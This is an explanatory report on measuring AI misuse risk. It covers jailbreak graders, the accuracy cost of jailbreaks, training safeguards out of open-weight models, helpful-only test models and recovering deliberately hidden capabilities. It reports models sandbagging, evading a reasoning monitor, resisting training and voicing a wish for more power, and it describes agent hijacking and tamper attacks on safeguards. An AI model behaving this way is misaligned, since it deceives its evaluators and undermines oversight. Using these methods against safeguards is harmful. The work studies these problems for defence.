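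Multiplying them also assumes that a model with the right knowledge will give a good answer whenever it complies. FAR.AI's first paper offers weak evidence against this. When the researchers retrained Llama 3.1 70B to stop refusing, its refusal rate on the 39 chemistry requests fell from 46% to 8%, but the share of accurate answers stayed at 15%. They had little confidence in that accuracy measure, but other researchers have studied answer quality much more closely.

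Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, began by trying to reproduce an attack whose inventors had claimed a 43% success rate against GPT-4. The answers they got were mostly empty or incoherent. Many earlier studies had counted an attack as successful if the reply contained no refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", so nonsense counted as a success.

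They wrote and collected 313 requests that the major AI companies all forbid, and devised a grader that scores each answer between 0 and 1:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

"Refused" is 1 if the model declined and 0 if it didn't. A language model rates how specific and how convincing the answer is, each on a five-point scale, and the formula converts each rating to a number from 0 to 1. For example, a vague but somewhat convincing answer might get 0.25 for being specific and 0.5 for being convincing, which average to 0.375. A test that only checked for refusals would count the same answer as a complete success.

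To check the grader, five people rated 1,361 answers, and the researchers took the median rating as correct. Searching for refusal phrases overstated success by an average of 0.48 on the same 0-to-1 scale, compared with 0.01 for StrongREJECT. The phrase search's ranking of attacks also correlated negatively with the human ranking (−0.39, against 0.85 for StrongREJECT). A company that used such a search to choose which attacks to defend against could have worked on the wrong ones.

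Souly and colleagues suspected that jailbreaks were making the models less capable. They tested this with two experiments that removed refusals from the comparison. In the first, they applied 37 jailbreaks to the forbidden requests and sent them to Dolphin, a model whose developers had removed its safety training. In the second, they applied the same jailbreaks to harmless exam questions and sent those to GPT-4o. In both experiments, the jailbreaks that were best at preventing refusals in ordinary models tended to produce worse answers.

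Jailbreaks could still get harmful answers from GPT-4o. It refused the 313 requests by default, but when the researchers picked the most effective of the 37 jailbreaks for each request, its average score was 0.95. A model's response to plain requests may therefore reveal little about its resistance to attack. But even an answer with a perfect score of 1 may not give an attacker any uplift, because the researchers chose requests that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour.

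Newer work shows that the choice of grader still greatly affects measured success rates. Nguyen and colleagues tried one family of attacks on three small open-weight models, in 150 cases total. A search for refusal phrases counted 144 successes (96.0%), while a grader following StrongREJECT's instructions counted four (2.7%). The researchers examined 50 of one model's answers and found that 31 only repeated the request in different words.

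Other graders make different mistakes. Some researchers use classifiers that detect toxic language, but *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) points out that a dangerous answer can be polite. In Nguyen's study, one trained classifier found no successes for an attack that the StrongREJECT-style grader scored at 37%. Nobody had independently checked either grader on these answers, so it isn't certain which was more accurate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates have this kind of problem because the rates either measure different things or measure the intended thing badly.

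### The jailbreak tax

Graders can judge whether an answer looks useful, but it takes an expert to tell whether instructions for a weapon would work. Even when an expert finds an answer wrong, the jailbreak may have impaired the model, or the model may never have known the right answer. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided both problems by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers. They instructed or trained versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 to refuse mathematics or biology questions, tried eight kinds of jailbreak on them, and marked the answers for correctness.

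The jailbreak tax is the share of a model's original accuracy that it loses:

tax = (original accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) / original accuracy

Accuracy after the jailbreak is measured only on questions the model answered, so refusals don't affect it. Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 93.9% of a set of school mathematics problems. Under the most damaging attack it lost 91% of that accuracy and got only about 8 in every 100 answers right. The largest loss in the study was 92%. But some attacks barely reduced the model's accuracy, so teaching it to refuse did not cause the drop.

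The researchers also tested Claude 3.5 Haiku with Anthropic's safety training in place. They rewrote mathematics problems to mention things like bombs and drugs, and the model refused about 93% of them. For comparison, they wrote equally strange but harmless versions about unicorns and magic potions. Some jailbreaks got the model to answer the harmful versions more than 99% of the time, but its accuracy fell by up to 26%.

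Attack success rates were a poor guide to these losses. Nikolić and colleagues found no clear relationship between how often a jailbreak worked and how much it reduced accuracy, whereas Souly and colleagues had found that more successful jailbreaks tended to cause larger losses. The two studies used different jailbreaks and tasks, which may explain the disagreement, but in both studies a high success rate did not mean good answers.

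The tax makes jailbreaking a poor way to measure what a model can do. Suppose an unrestricted model answers 80% of a set of questions correctly. A tester who has only the protected version finds a jailbreak that works on half the questions and carries a tax of 40%. The tester gets correct answers to 24% of the questions (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6) and may conclude that the model knows very little. The biosecurity experts whom Anthropic taught to jailbreak its model in 2023 could have underestimated the model for the same reason.

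It is less clear how much this matters for the newest models. Nikolić and colleagues found no sign that the jailbreak tax was lower for larger versions of Llama 3.1. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), written by Anthropic employees, found that it was lower for Anthropic's more capable models. They applied 28 jailbreaks to harmless questions from five biology and science benchmarks. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model tested, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7% when set to think for as long as possible. Weaker models often failed to understand the questions after the jailbreaks had altered them.

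Even the 7.7% average loss comes mostly from one benchmark, a set of problems about planning DNA cloning, where Opus 4.6's accuracy fell from 97.0% to 73.2%. On the other four, the average loss was about 3.5%. Jailbreaks generally reduced accuracy more on questions that needed reasoning than on those that mainly tested recall. The authors call this pattern suggestive because they had only five benchmarks.

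An average over 28 jailbreaks may also overstate the accuracy loss for a skilled attacker. Most of the 28 couldn't get past Anthropic's current classifiers, so an attacker would have little use for them. The strongest one got past the classifiers for 92–100% of 25 harmful biology requests, depending on the model, and reduced the accuracy of Opus 4.6 by only about 2% at its highest thinking setting. Zhu and colleagues tested only one company's models and assumed that the losses would be similar on dangerous questions. Still, their results are good evidence against expecting a jailbroken model to be too impaired to help, and they advise developers not to rely on such losses when arguing that a model is safe.

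Longer tasks may be an exception. In a preliminary test, Zhu and colleagues gave a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6 a set of 30 biology research tasks that required it to use tools and delegate work to other copies of itself. Nine jailbreaks reduced its score by 40% on average, compared with 8–15% on the question sets. The researchers had adapted attacks designed for single questions, and a more skilled attacker might lose less, but this has not been tested. A developer who counts on the 40% loss may therefore overestimate its safeguards. A tester who reaches the model only through a jailbreak may also underestimate what the model can do.

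## Open-weight models, whose safeguards can be removed

Someone who downloads an open-weight model may not need a jailbreak. They can run the model on their own machines, where the developer can't block requests with a classifier, monitor conversations or ban accounts. The downloaded model still has its refusal training, but people can usually remove it with further training. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) warned in July 2026, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, that the loss of control is permanent, because a developer can't withdraw copies that people already have.

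A test of the released model's refusals therefore measures only the first obstacle an attacker faces. The model's capabilities after someone has altered it matter more. An attacker can remove the refusals and can also train the model to be better at the dangerous task. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) accepts that a developer should test a reasonable range of such changes before publishing a model's weights (its parameters).

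### The safety gap in Llama 3

FAR.AI's 2025 toolkit for open-weight models compares each model before and after its refusals are removed. Dombrowski and colleagues call the difference the "safety gap". They measured it in five of Meta's Llama 3 models, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. As before, they multiplied knowledge and compliance scores, this time for biology. One way they removed refusals was a short round of extra training on 51 examples.

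The smallest model answered about 55% of the WMDP biology questions correctly and the largest about 85%. Removing refusals hardly changed these scores, but it raised compliance with the dangerous requests from under 5% for most of the original models to as much as 95% for the altered ones.

The gap grows with size because larger models know more, and refusals hide most of that knowledge. For example, if the smallest and largest models both complied with 4% of requests before the alteration and 95% after it, the smallest model's combined score would rise from 0.02 to 0.52 and the largest model's from 0.03 to 0.81. Someone who tested only the released versions would see almost no difference between the two, although the largest is 400 times the size of the smallest.

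The scores probably understate how fast the gap grows. The WMDP questions have four options, so a model that knew nothing would get about 25% by guessing. Correcting for guessing reduces the smallest model's 55% to 40%, but the largest model's 85% only to 80%.

The combined score does not account for answer quality, and the extra training typically made answers to harmless trivia 10 to 30 percentage points worse, though the loss was smaller in larger models. Dombrowski and colleagues found the same growth in the safety gap in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models. They studied only these two families, and neither had safeguards designed to resist retraining.

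### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it tried to make the larger one, gpt-oss-120b, as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls this "malicious fine-tuning".

They imagined an attacker with expertise in machine learning, good infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. This attacker could not build a comparable model from scratch but could do a lot of further training. Such a strong attacker is relevant to biological risk, even though OpenAI's "High" capability threshold in biology concerns meaningful help to novices, because a skilled group could alter the model once and then give it to novices.

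OpenAI used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and its trainers reward the results they want. Rewarding compliance with unsafe requests brought the refusal rate close to 0% without reducing the model's general abilities. For biology, OpenAI also trained the model to use a web browser, answer specialist questions and find mistakes in laboratory protocols. For cybersecurity, it used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the player must break into a practice system to find hidden text.

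Wallace and colleagues mainly compared gpt-oss with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had already judged to be below High capability. For the biology tests, they used a helpful-only version of o3. They also compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

The biology results show that testing only the released version can be misleading. On a set of long-form questions about creating biological threats, the released gpt-oss scored 0% because it refused to answer, while the altered version scored above the expert baseline of about 20%. Refusals mattered much less on the other tests. The altered model scored one point higher than o3 on a test of tacit laboratory knowledge and worse than o3 on OpenAI's three other biology tests. It still fell short of experts at debugging protocols. In four outside tests from SecureBio,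 a biosecurity non-profit, it performed about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing.

Training achieved much less in cybersecurity. The altered model did slightly better on professional-level challenges, but the gain was within the margin of error, and the model still scored below o3. Neither model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. The released gpt-oss had never refused these cyber tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. It mostly failed because it managed its time and tools badly or gave up too early, and training on a few hundred more security exercises did little to fix that.

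OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High capability in either field, even after this training. OpenAI also examined whether the release would give the public new biological capabilities, and found that another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss on most of its biology tests. Wallace and colleagues say these findings contributed to the decision to release the model.

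If anything, the comparison overstated the risk of gpt-oss relative to other open-weight models, because OpenAI did not give those models the same malicious training. But Wallace and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in judging each release by the risk it adds, which is that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could eventually reach a dangerous level.

### How hard did OpenAI try?

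Wallace and colleagues concede that their training sets were small and their tools simple, and that they did not try adding back the hazardous documents filtered out of the model's original training data. Any of these could have led them to underestimate what an attacker might achieve.

OpenAI later explained that it had asked outsiders to review its methods because repeating the training would have taken too many resources. One reviewer was METR (2025), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's published account. OpenAI would consider only suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain.

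METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI reported adopting nine. METR considered six of the 17 urgent and was satisfied with OpenAI's response to five of those, including all four about drawing out the model's abilities. OpenAI adopted only two of the six requests for more tests. Within its narrow limits, the review is decent evidence that OpenAI made a serious attempt.

METR's remaining objection was that OpenAI would not say what results would have put gpt-oss in the High category. OpenAI told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not share them, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them. This is a substantial omission because much of the argument for release depends on a comparison with o3, which was rated below High and which gpt-oss generally did not outperform. Yet o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests.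 It fell short on ProtocolQA, which tests protocol debugging, and later on a new troubleshooting test. Outsiders can check the comparison with o3, but they can't check whether OpenAI was right to rate o3 below High.

METR was not asked to judge whether releasing the weights was wise, or what better-resourced actors might do, such as a biology company that retrains the model heavily for legitimate research and publishes the result, which others could then modify again. OpenAI could also test only the training methods it had in 2025, while people can apply later methods to the same weights.

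### What a 94% jailbreak rate says about DeepSeek

The following month, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published its own tests of open-weight models. It compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* notes that the testers ran the weights locally instead of using the companies' online services.

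According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model did better than the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks.

DeepSeek was much further behind on safeguards. Its most secure model, R1-0528, responded to 94% of openly malicious requests when the testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American reference models. This is strong evidence that DeepSeek's refusals did little to stop someone using a publicly known jailbreak, but poor evidence that its models were more dangerous when used by a determined attacker.

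A low rate of compliance with jailbroken requests guarantees little about an open-weight model, because someone can train away its refusals. Suppose a weaker model can do 40% of a set of dangerous tasks and complies with 94% of jailbroken requests, while a stronger one can do 60% of the tasks and complies with 8%. If compliance doesn't depend on the task, the jailbreak gets an attacker about 38% of the tasks from the weaker model and 5% from the stronger one. Once the refusals have been trained away, the figures are close to 40% and 60%, and the stronger model is the more dangerous. OpenAI had already used some extra training to remove almost all refusals from gpt-oss, one of the American models CAISI tested.

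CAISI's later reports do not all cover both capability and safeguards. Its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro covered only capability and put the model about eight months behind the leading American models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), on an open-weight model from another Chinese company, covered capability and safeguards in separate sections. It found GLM-5.2's cyber abilities similar to those of Opus 4.6, a closed Anthropic model released four months earlier.

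GLM-5.2's refusals depended on how testers framed the request. It refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even when testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused when they gave it ten tasks that involved developing working exploits without the malicious framing. CAISI describes these results as a lower bound on misuse because they cover only prompting, and people can also remove the refusals from an open-weight model.

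CAISI did not test a version of GLM-5.2 with the refusals removed. For cyber tasks this probably made little difference, because the model was already cooperating. AISI also found that safeguards barely impeded its own cyber tests of recent open-weight models. When DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused, the testers tried again. The omission matters more in biology. CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models did, but it did not check whether the answers were correct. Its capability tests covered general science, not dangerous biology.

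*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, a joint British and American evaluation, gives a clearer example of models with similar safeguard results but different capabilities. It appeared in July 2026, days before the planned release of the weights of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Like GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 helped with exploit development, and neither Chinese model's safeguards blocked it. In a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, however, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and GLM-5.2 only step 11, a difference that the safeguard results would not have helped anyone predict. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps with their external filters switched off.

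How long open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones may be more informative than their jailbreak rate. AISI estimated that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed models in cybersecurity, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. Defenders therefore have roughly four to seven months before abilities that developers of closed models now protect with classifiers become available without them. AISI cautioned that the estimate doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will match the unusually large advances of two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, in April 2026.

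### When refusals still matter

Many people use open-weight models through a website or another company's servers, without handling the weights. The host can add classifiers, monitor use and ban accounts. OpenAI expects the companies that deploy gpt-oss to make their own safety decisions. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers without extra filters, and warns that tests of Z.ai's online service might give different results. An attack success rate can therefore be useful for a hosted model, provided the testers attacked the service that people use.

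Refusals may also stop casual users who lack the skill or equipment to retrain a model, but this protection weakens once someone else publishes a retrained version. Wallace and colleagues point out that people have already published "uncensored" versions of many open-weight models. A casual user might only need to find one, along with a computer that can run it or a host willing to run it.

Other people remove the safeguards by accident. A company might weaken a model's refusals by retraining it on harmless customer-service conversations, then offer the model to the public. Refusals that survived ordinary retraining would help prevent this, even if a determined attacker could still remove them.

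Safeguards matter most when the person running the model wants them to work. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in text such as an email, and an AI agent that reads it follows them against its user's wishes. NIST reported that agents built on R1-0528 were, on average, 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents built on leading American models. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole login details. The user is the victim here and has no reason to remove the safeguards, so a high attack success rate is direct evidence of danger even though the weights are public.

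### Safeguards built to survive retraining

Some researchers have tried to make refusals harder to remove, for instance by simulating an attacker's retraining while they train the model. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works by applying nine kinds of alteration to 21 open-weight models with up to about 8 billion parameters. Five of the models had special defences. Some alterations were malicious, while others imitated harmless retraining.

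For each combination of model and alteration, the researchers tried 40 different settings and kept the one that produced the most harmful answers, as rated by StrongREJECT on a scale from 0 to 1. They counted only settings that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than 10%. Without that limit, an attack could appear to succeed by wrecking the model. When they maximised harmfulness alone, one Qwen model's score on the knowledge test fell from 59% to 18%.

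All 21 models failed, including those with defences, with worst-case harmfulness scores above 0.74. One defence, TAR, lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, but the defended model scored only about 0.18 on the knowledge test before any attack, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended version. Hossain and colleagues themselves then applied seven defences to three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful.

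The defences did better against weaker attackers. When the researchers limited an attack to 64 training steps with 2% harmful data, and tuned a defence called Booster to resist it, the harmfulness score for one model fell from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, scores stayed at 0.82 or higher. A developer could truthfully report the 0.07 as evidence of a strong safeguard, so readers need to know how much retraining the testers allowed. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) found that two such defences could also fail against simpler methods that involved no retraining.

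*TamperBench* mostly tested small models, although in preliminary tests undefended models with 32 and 70 billion parameters were just as easy to alter. It also covered only defences that try to preserve refusals. Another approach is to filter the training data so that the model never learns dangerous knowledge. If filtering worked, the altered model would still comply with harmful requests but give worse answers, so the evidence that it worked would come from a capability test.

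OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss was not very encouraging. The company filtered out hazardous biosecurity material and also roughly halved the amount of data from several biology-related sources. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without this reduction, and found that gpt-oss did about as well on biology. They suggest that an attacker might gain little by adding biology data back. But the comparison tested a general reduction in biology data, so it doesn't show how much an attacker could gain by restoring the hazardous documents OpenAI removed.

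## Whether a helpful-only model shows what a determined user could get

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train away its refusals. With a closed model, only the developer can do this, so the developer makes a helpful-only version for testers. A low score from that version is reassuring only if a determined user couldn't get much more out of the same model. But removing refusals can change a model in other ways, and testers may not bring out its full capabilities even when it never refuses.

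### How developers make a helpful-only model

Developers publish little about how they make helpful-only models. In its June 2026 system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic describes helpful-only versions as models whose harmlessness training it has undone through further training. OpenAI did something similar to gpt-oss by rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. A developer could also leave out refusal training, but this doesn't always work. Researchers took open models that had completed only the first stage of training and taught them to follow instructions using only harmless mathematics problems. Some of these models still often refused harmful requests.

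The same researchers examined existing helpful-only models, including versions of Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and found several side effects. The helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 still often refused harmful requests, and when it complied, it often expressed regret if the user asked about it afterwards. Most of the models went along with users who described delusions. When the researchers gave the helpful-only Opus 4.5 a goal that conflicted with scoring well, it also sandbagged on simple arithmetic much more often than the ordinary version did.

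To test whether the training caused such problems, the researchers made their own helpful-only versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models. They trained these models on examples of compliance with harmful requests, plus math questions to preserve general abilities. Many of the same problems appeared, and some of the models' answers expressed a wish for more power or fewer restrictions. Training on the same amount of harmless data did not produce these changes, so the compliance examples probably caused them.

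The researchers reduced most of the side effects by also training the models on a written description of how a helpful-only assistant should behave. But the models still often went along with delusions, and one version of this training made them sandbag more. A helpful-only model therefore differs from the original in more than its lack of refusals, and how much it differs depends on how the developer made it.

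Even an imperfect helpful-only model can provide evidence about a capability when the fully trained model refuses to attempt the task. In July 2026, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 on running online influence campaigns. The fully trained model refused, while the helpful-only version tried but fell well short of what an autonomous campaign would require.

### What else elicitation adds

After removing refusals, testers also write detailed task instructions, give the model tools, let it think for longer, allow repeated attempts and sometimes train it on the task. In most of Anthropic's human-run biology tests, participants had a version of Mythos 5 with extended thinking, web search and research tools. In one trial, each team had a biologist with a PhD, an operational expert and an experienced user of language models.

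These choices can greatly change a result. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 had to complete a harmful side task without making a second model that could read its reasoning suspicious. It almost never succeeded with the standard instructions, but when Anthropic used an automated search to find better ones, the success rate rose to 9.2%. Fine-tuning on successful examples helped less and made the model decline the side task more often. Anthropic concluded that the first result had substantially underestimated the model's ability.

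More time and information can help too. In a task on designing RNA sequences, Anthropic first gave its models two hours of tool use. It then gave them 24 hours, twice as much text to work with and reports from eight earlier attempts. Mythos 5 improved on most measures, including the quality of its best designs, but the test doesn't show which change mattered most.

Repeated attempts help most when the user can recognise a good answer. A user writing a software exploit, for example, can run each attempt and keep the one that works. But someone with 20 laboratory protocols may be unable to tell which is right without trying them, so even a high chance that one of them is right may not help much.

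### The helpful-only version of Mythos 5

Anthropic tested the biological abilities of Mythos 5 on two versions of the model. It used a helpful-only version from an earlier stage of training for expert red teaming, uplift trials and automated tests on known biological weapons. It used the final model for automated tests relevant to novel weapons and for an exercise on protecting crops, because refusals did not affect those results. Anthropic says in a footnote to the system card that it did not directly compare the two versions, though it expected their dangerous capabilities to be broadly similar.

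The helpful-only version also had some reluctance left. Anthropic had another model, Claude Mythos Preview, read 2,440 test transcripts and score them for signs of refusal, deliberate error or half-hearted help. Of these, 1,700 came from the helpful-only version's automated biology tests, and the rest came from tests of AI research and cybersecurity. A researcher then read the nine transcripts that scored above a low threshold.

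In six of the nine cases, the helpful-only model considered in its reasoning whether to refuse a dangerous task, then decided to make a full effort. In two others, it said it intended not to try too hard at designing DNA that would evade gene synthesis companies' screening. In the ninth, it declined to cheat on a programming benchmark. The eight biology cases are about one in 200 of the biology transcripts.

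Anthropic gave three reasons for thinking that this reluctance had not changed its conclusions. The first was that the model did not appear to refuse or do materially worse work as a result. This is fairly convincing for the six cases in which the model decided to make a full effort, but weaker for the other two. In those two cases, Anthropic could not tell whether the answers had suffered, because models make similar compromises on that task for purely technical reasons.

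Anthropic also argued that the model's responses made the limitations of its work clear, so expert testers would have noticed any hesitation and overcome it. That is plausible when an expert is working with the model, but nobody was there to push back during the automated tests. The transcript check covered only automated tests, so it provides no direct evidence about the human-run exercises.

The last reason is the strongest. Several of the results that mattered most to Anthropic's assessment came from harmless tasks, such as the crop exercise, where there was no reason to expect the model to hold back. Anthropic had also run about 1,450 automated investigations of the helpful-only version's behaviour and found few important differences from the final model. The largest differences were in the helpful-only version's apparent wellbeing and in how well its actions matched its stated views.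 For example, it would describe a request as inappropriate and then help anyway.

But none of this rules out the possibility that training away the model's refusals also made it less capable. Reading transcripts can reveal a model that talks about holding back, but it can't show whether the model would have answered better before that training. Anthropic could have checked by giving both versions the same harmless biology tasks.

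The difference could matter because Anthropic found it hard to decide whether Mythos 5 had reached its threshold for novel weapons. Anthropic decided that it had not, and one of the main reasons was the model's poor strategic judgement. The model tended to accept whatever plan a user proposed, and sometimes carried out plans after noticing flaws in them. Much of the evidence came from exercises with the helpful-only version, and helpful-only training can make a model less likely to question its user. Some of the poor judgement may therefore have been a side effect of preparing the model for testing.

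If so, an attacker with a good jailbreak might get better help from the final model than Anthropic's testers got from the helpful-only one. This is speculative, but Anthropic raised a similar concern in its September 2026 system card for Mythos 5.1. Testers found that the helpful-only model gave over-optimistic plans, made scaling errors and rarely produced new ideas. Anthropic also saw some of these flaws in the ordinary model, but said they might be more pronounced in the helpful-only version.

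### Testing elicitation on abilities known to be there

Training away refusals may not help if a model hides an ability by giving bad answers. A model might recognise a test and underperform to avoid new restrictions. A dishonest developer might also train a model to underperform in an audit, or a failed attempt to remove dangerous knowledge might leave it hidden but intact. Researchers know of few natural examples, so they create artificial ones.

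Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to perform well when a prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. The password reveals how much ability is hidden, so researchers can measure how much of it a tester recovers without the password:

recovery = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (score with password − locked score)

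For example, if a model scores 80% with the password, 30% without it and 75% after elicitation, the tester has recovered 90% of the hidden ability.

On tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems, fine-tuning on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. When the examples came from a weaker model, the locked models ended up better than that model but often far below their true ability. Greenblatt and colleagues pointed out that this weakened the conclusions of Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which had used examples from an earlier Claude model.

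They also tried reinforcement learning, which needs no examples, only a way to recognise good answers. It recovered most of the hidden ability in coding but worked less well in mathematics, where the locked model was imitating a model that hardly ever found the right answer, so the training had few successes to reward. The same problem could arise with dangerous abilities beyond those of human experts, because nobody could write good examples and the model might never produce a good answer to reward.

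*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a later experiment in which one team tried to hide models' abilities from another. The first team prepared five models, two of which were sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, on at least one test. The second team had to identify the sandbagging models. Without training the models, it classified only one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagging model and wrongly flagging all three harmless ones. Prompting was particularly misleading because even apparently unrelated prompts raised the harmless models' scores.

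Fine-tuning was much better at recovering the hidden ability. One correct example from the relevant test was enough to restore full performance in both sandbagging models. The team ran out of time to try this on one of them, so that result came from later analysis. The team still classified only two models correctly, partly because fine-tuning also improved a harmless model by ten percentage points. This matters less in a capability test, where the aim is to find the model's best performance, not to decide whether it was sandbagging.

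Training the models not to refuse did not recover any hidden capabilities. Refusals fell almost to zero, but scores on most of the other tests went down. Earlier researchers had more success with this method, but they often used training examples much closer to the test questions. Taylor and colleagues list anti-refusal training among the ways a developer might accidentally cause hidden underperformance, because it corrects only open refusals. A helpful-only model could therefore answer every question and still perform below its true ability.

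Reinforcement learning can also fail to bring out a model's abilities. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained to underperform could resist reinforcement learning on biosecurity tasks modelled on OpenAI's gpt-oss tests, though fine-tuning on example solutions quickly recovered the ability.

Testers can also recover hidden abilities without retraining the model. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, adjusted part of a model's internal activity to match its activity when it answers honestly. Across eleven password-locked models, they recovered 94–101% of the hidden performance on multiple-choice questions, about as much as fine-tuning did. The method failed on a harder type of lock that disrupts the model's internal activity every time it runs. It also needs a few examples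 of the model answering honestly. Le and colleagues got these by using the password, but someone testing an unfamiliar model might not have any examples.

These high recovery rates may be due more to weak locks than to effective methods. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) reports full recovery on password locks in three models, even when the researchers used the wrong password. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues argue that success on such easily unlocked models is poor evidence that a method would work on more capable ones. Greenblatt and colleagues had already warned that real hidden abilities might depend on context in much more complicated ways than password-locked abilities do.

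The experiments still give good reason to fine-tune on correct examples of the test task when they are available, because this worked in several studies where other methods failed. But the experiments don't provide a recovery rate for Mythos 5. Nobody knows its true ability, and Anthropic's transcript check found no concerning sandbagging by the final model.

### Do these tests understate or overstate the threat?

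One objection to capability tests is that users will find better methods after release. A few dozen testers have days or weeks, while a popular model has millions of users who can share what they learn for as long as it is available. Anthropic expects that better prompting and software would fix some of the weaknesses its testers found in Mythos 5, including invented citations and a tendency to lose track of requirements in long sessions. Password-lock experiments don't measure this kind of improvement, because they test only whether someone can recover an ability that the right prompt would already reveal. New tools or extensive further training could improve a model beyond what any prompt would reveal.

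The opposite objection is that testers have skills and resources that most attackers lack. Anthropic's experience supports this. The company reports that getting the best scientific work out of its models takes substantial expertise in both science and language models, and often several rounds of revision. When users guided the models badly, performance fell rapidly. Of three chemistry experts who tested Mythos 5.1, two rated its help as comparable to that of a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it zero. Users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried them into their plans.

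Fine-tuning can also lead a tester to overestimate what people who can't retrain the model could get from it. In Taylor's experiment, one sandbagging model scored 13 points higher with its password, but fine-tuning on a single example raised its score by about 35 points. The extra gain could be relevant to someone who had stolen the model's parameters.

The testers' advantage matters less if others can easily acquire it. Once someone has found an effective prompt or built a useful tool, a novice can copy it in minutes. Scientific judgement is harder to copy, so a novice may still get worse results than an expert using the same prompt. I therefore expect an advantage from skill with language models to disappear sooner than one from knowledge of biology.

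The answer also depends on the attacker. If the concern is a lone novice, a test run by specialists probably overstates the immediate danger. But Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons concerns a well-resourced team, which could hire its own biologists and language-model experts and work for months. Such a team might well get more out of the model than Anthropic's testers did, if it could get past the safeguards or steal the model.

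## Safeguard tests for Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent in 2025

An attacker who can't steal a closed model has to get past its safeguards. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each released a product whose safety depended largely on how hard its safeguards were to bypass. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May. In July OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that browses the web, runs code and carries out tasks for its user. Both companies added stronger protections because their capability tests could no longer rule out that these models could help a novice make a biological weapon, though neither company had proof that they could.

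### Two models near a threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a capability threshold for models that could significantly help novices with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The policy required a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) for any model that was over the threshold or that Anthropic had not yet shown to be sufficiently far below it. Opus 4 needed the protections for the second reason.

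Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains why. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below the threshold not to need the new protections. Opus 4 did clearly better on some of the proxy tests for weapons work, including tasks on acquiring a virus, and some outside red-teamers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested. Anthropic was still evaluating Opus 4 at release and said it might remove the new protections if they proved unnecessary. Claude Sonnet 4, released at the same time, had improved less and kept the older protections.

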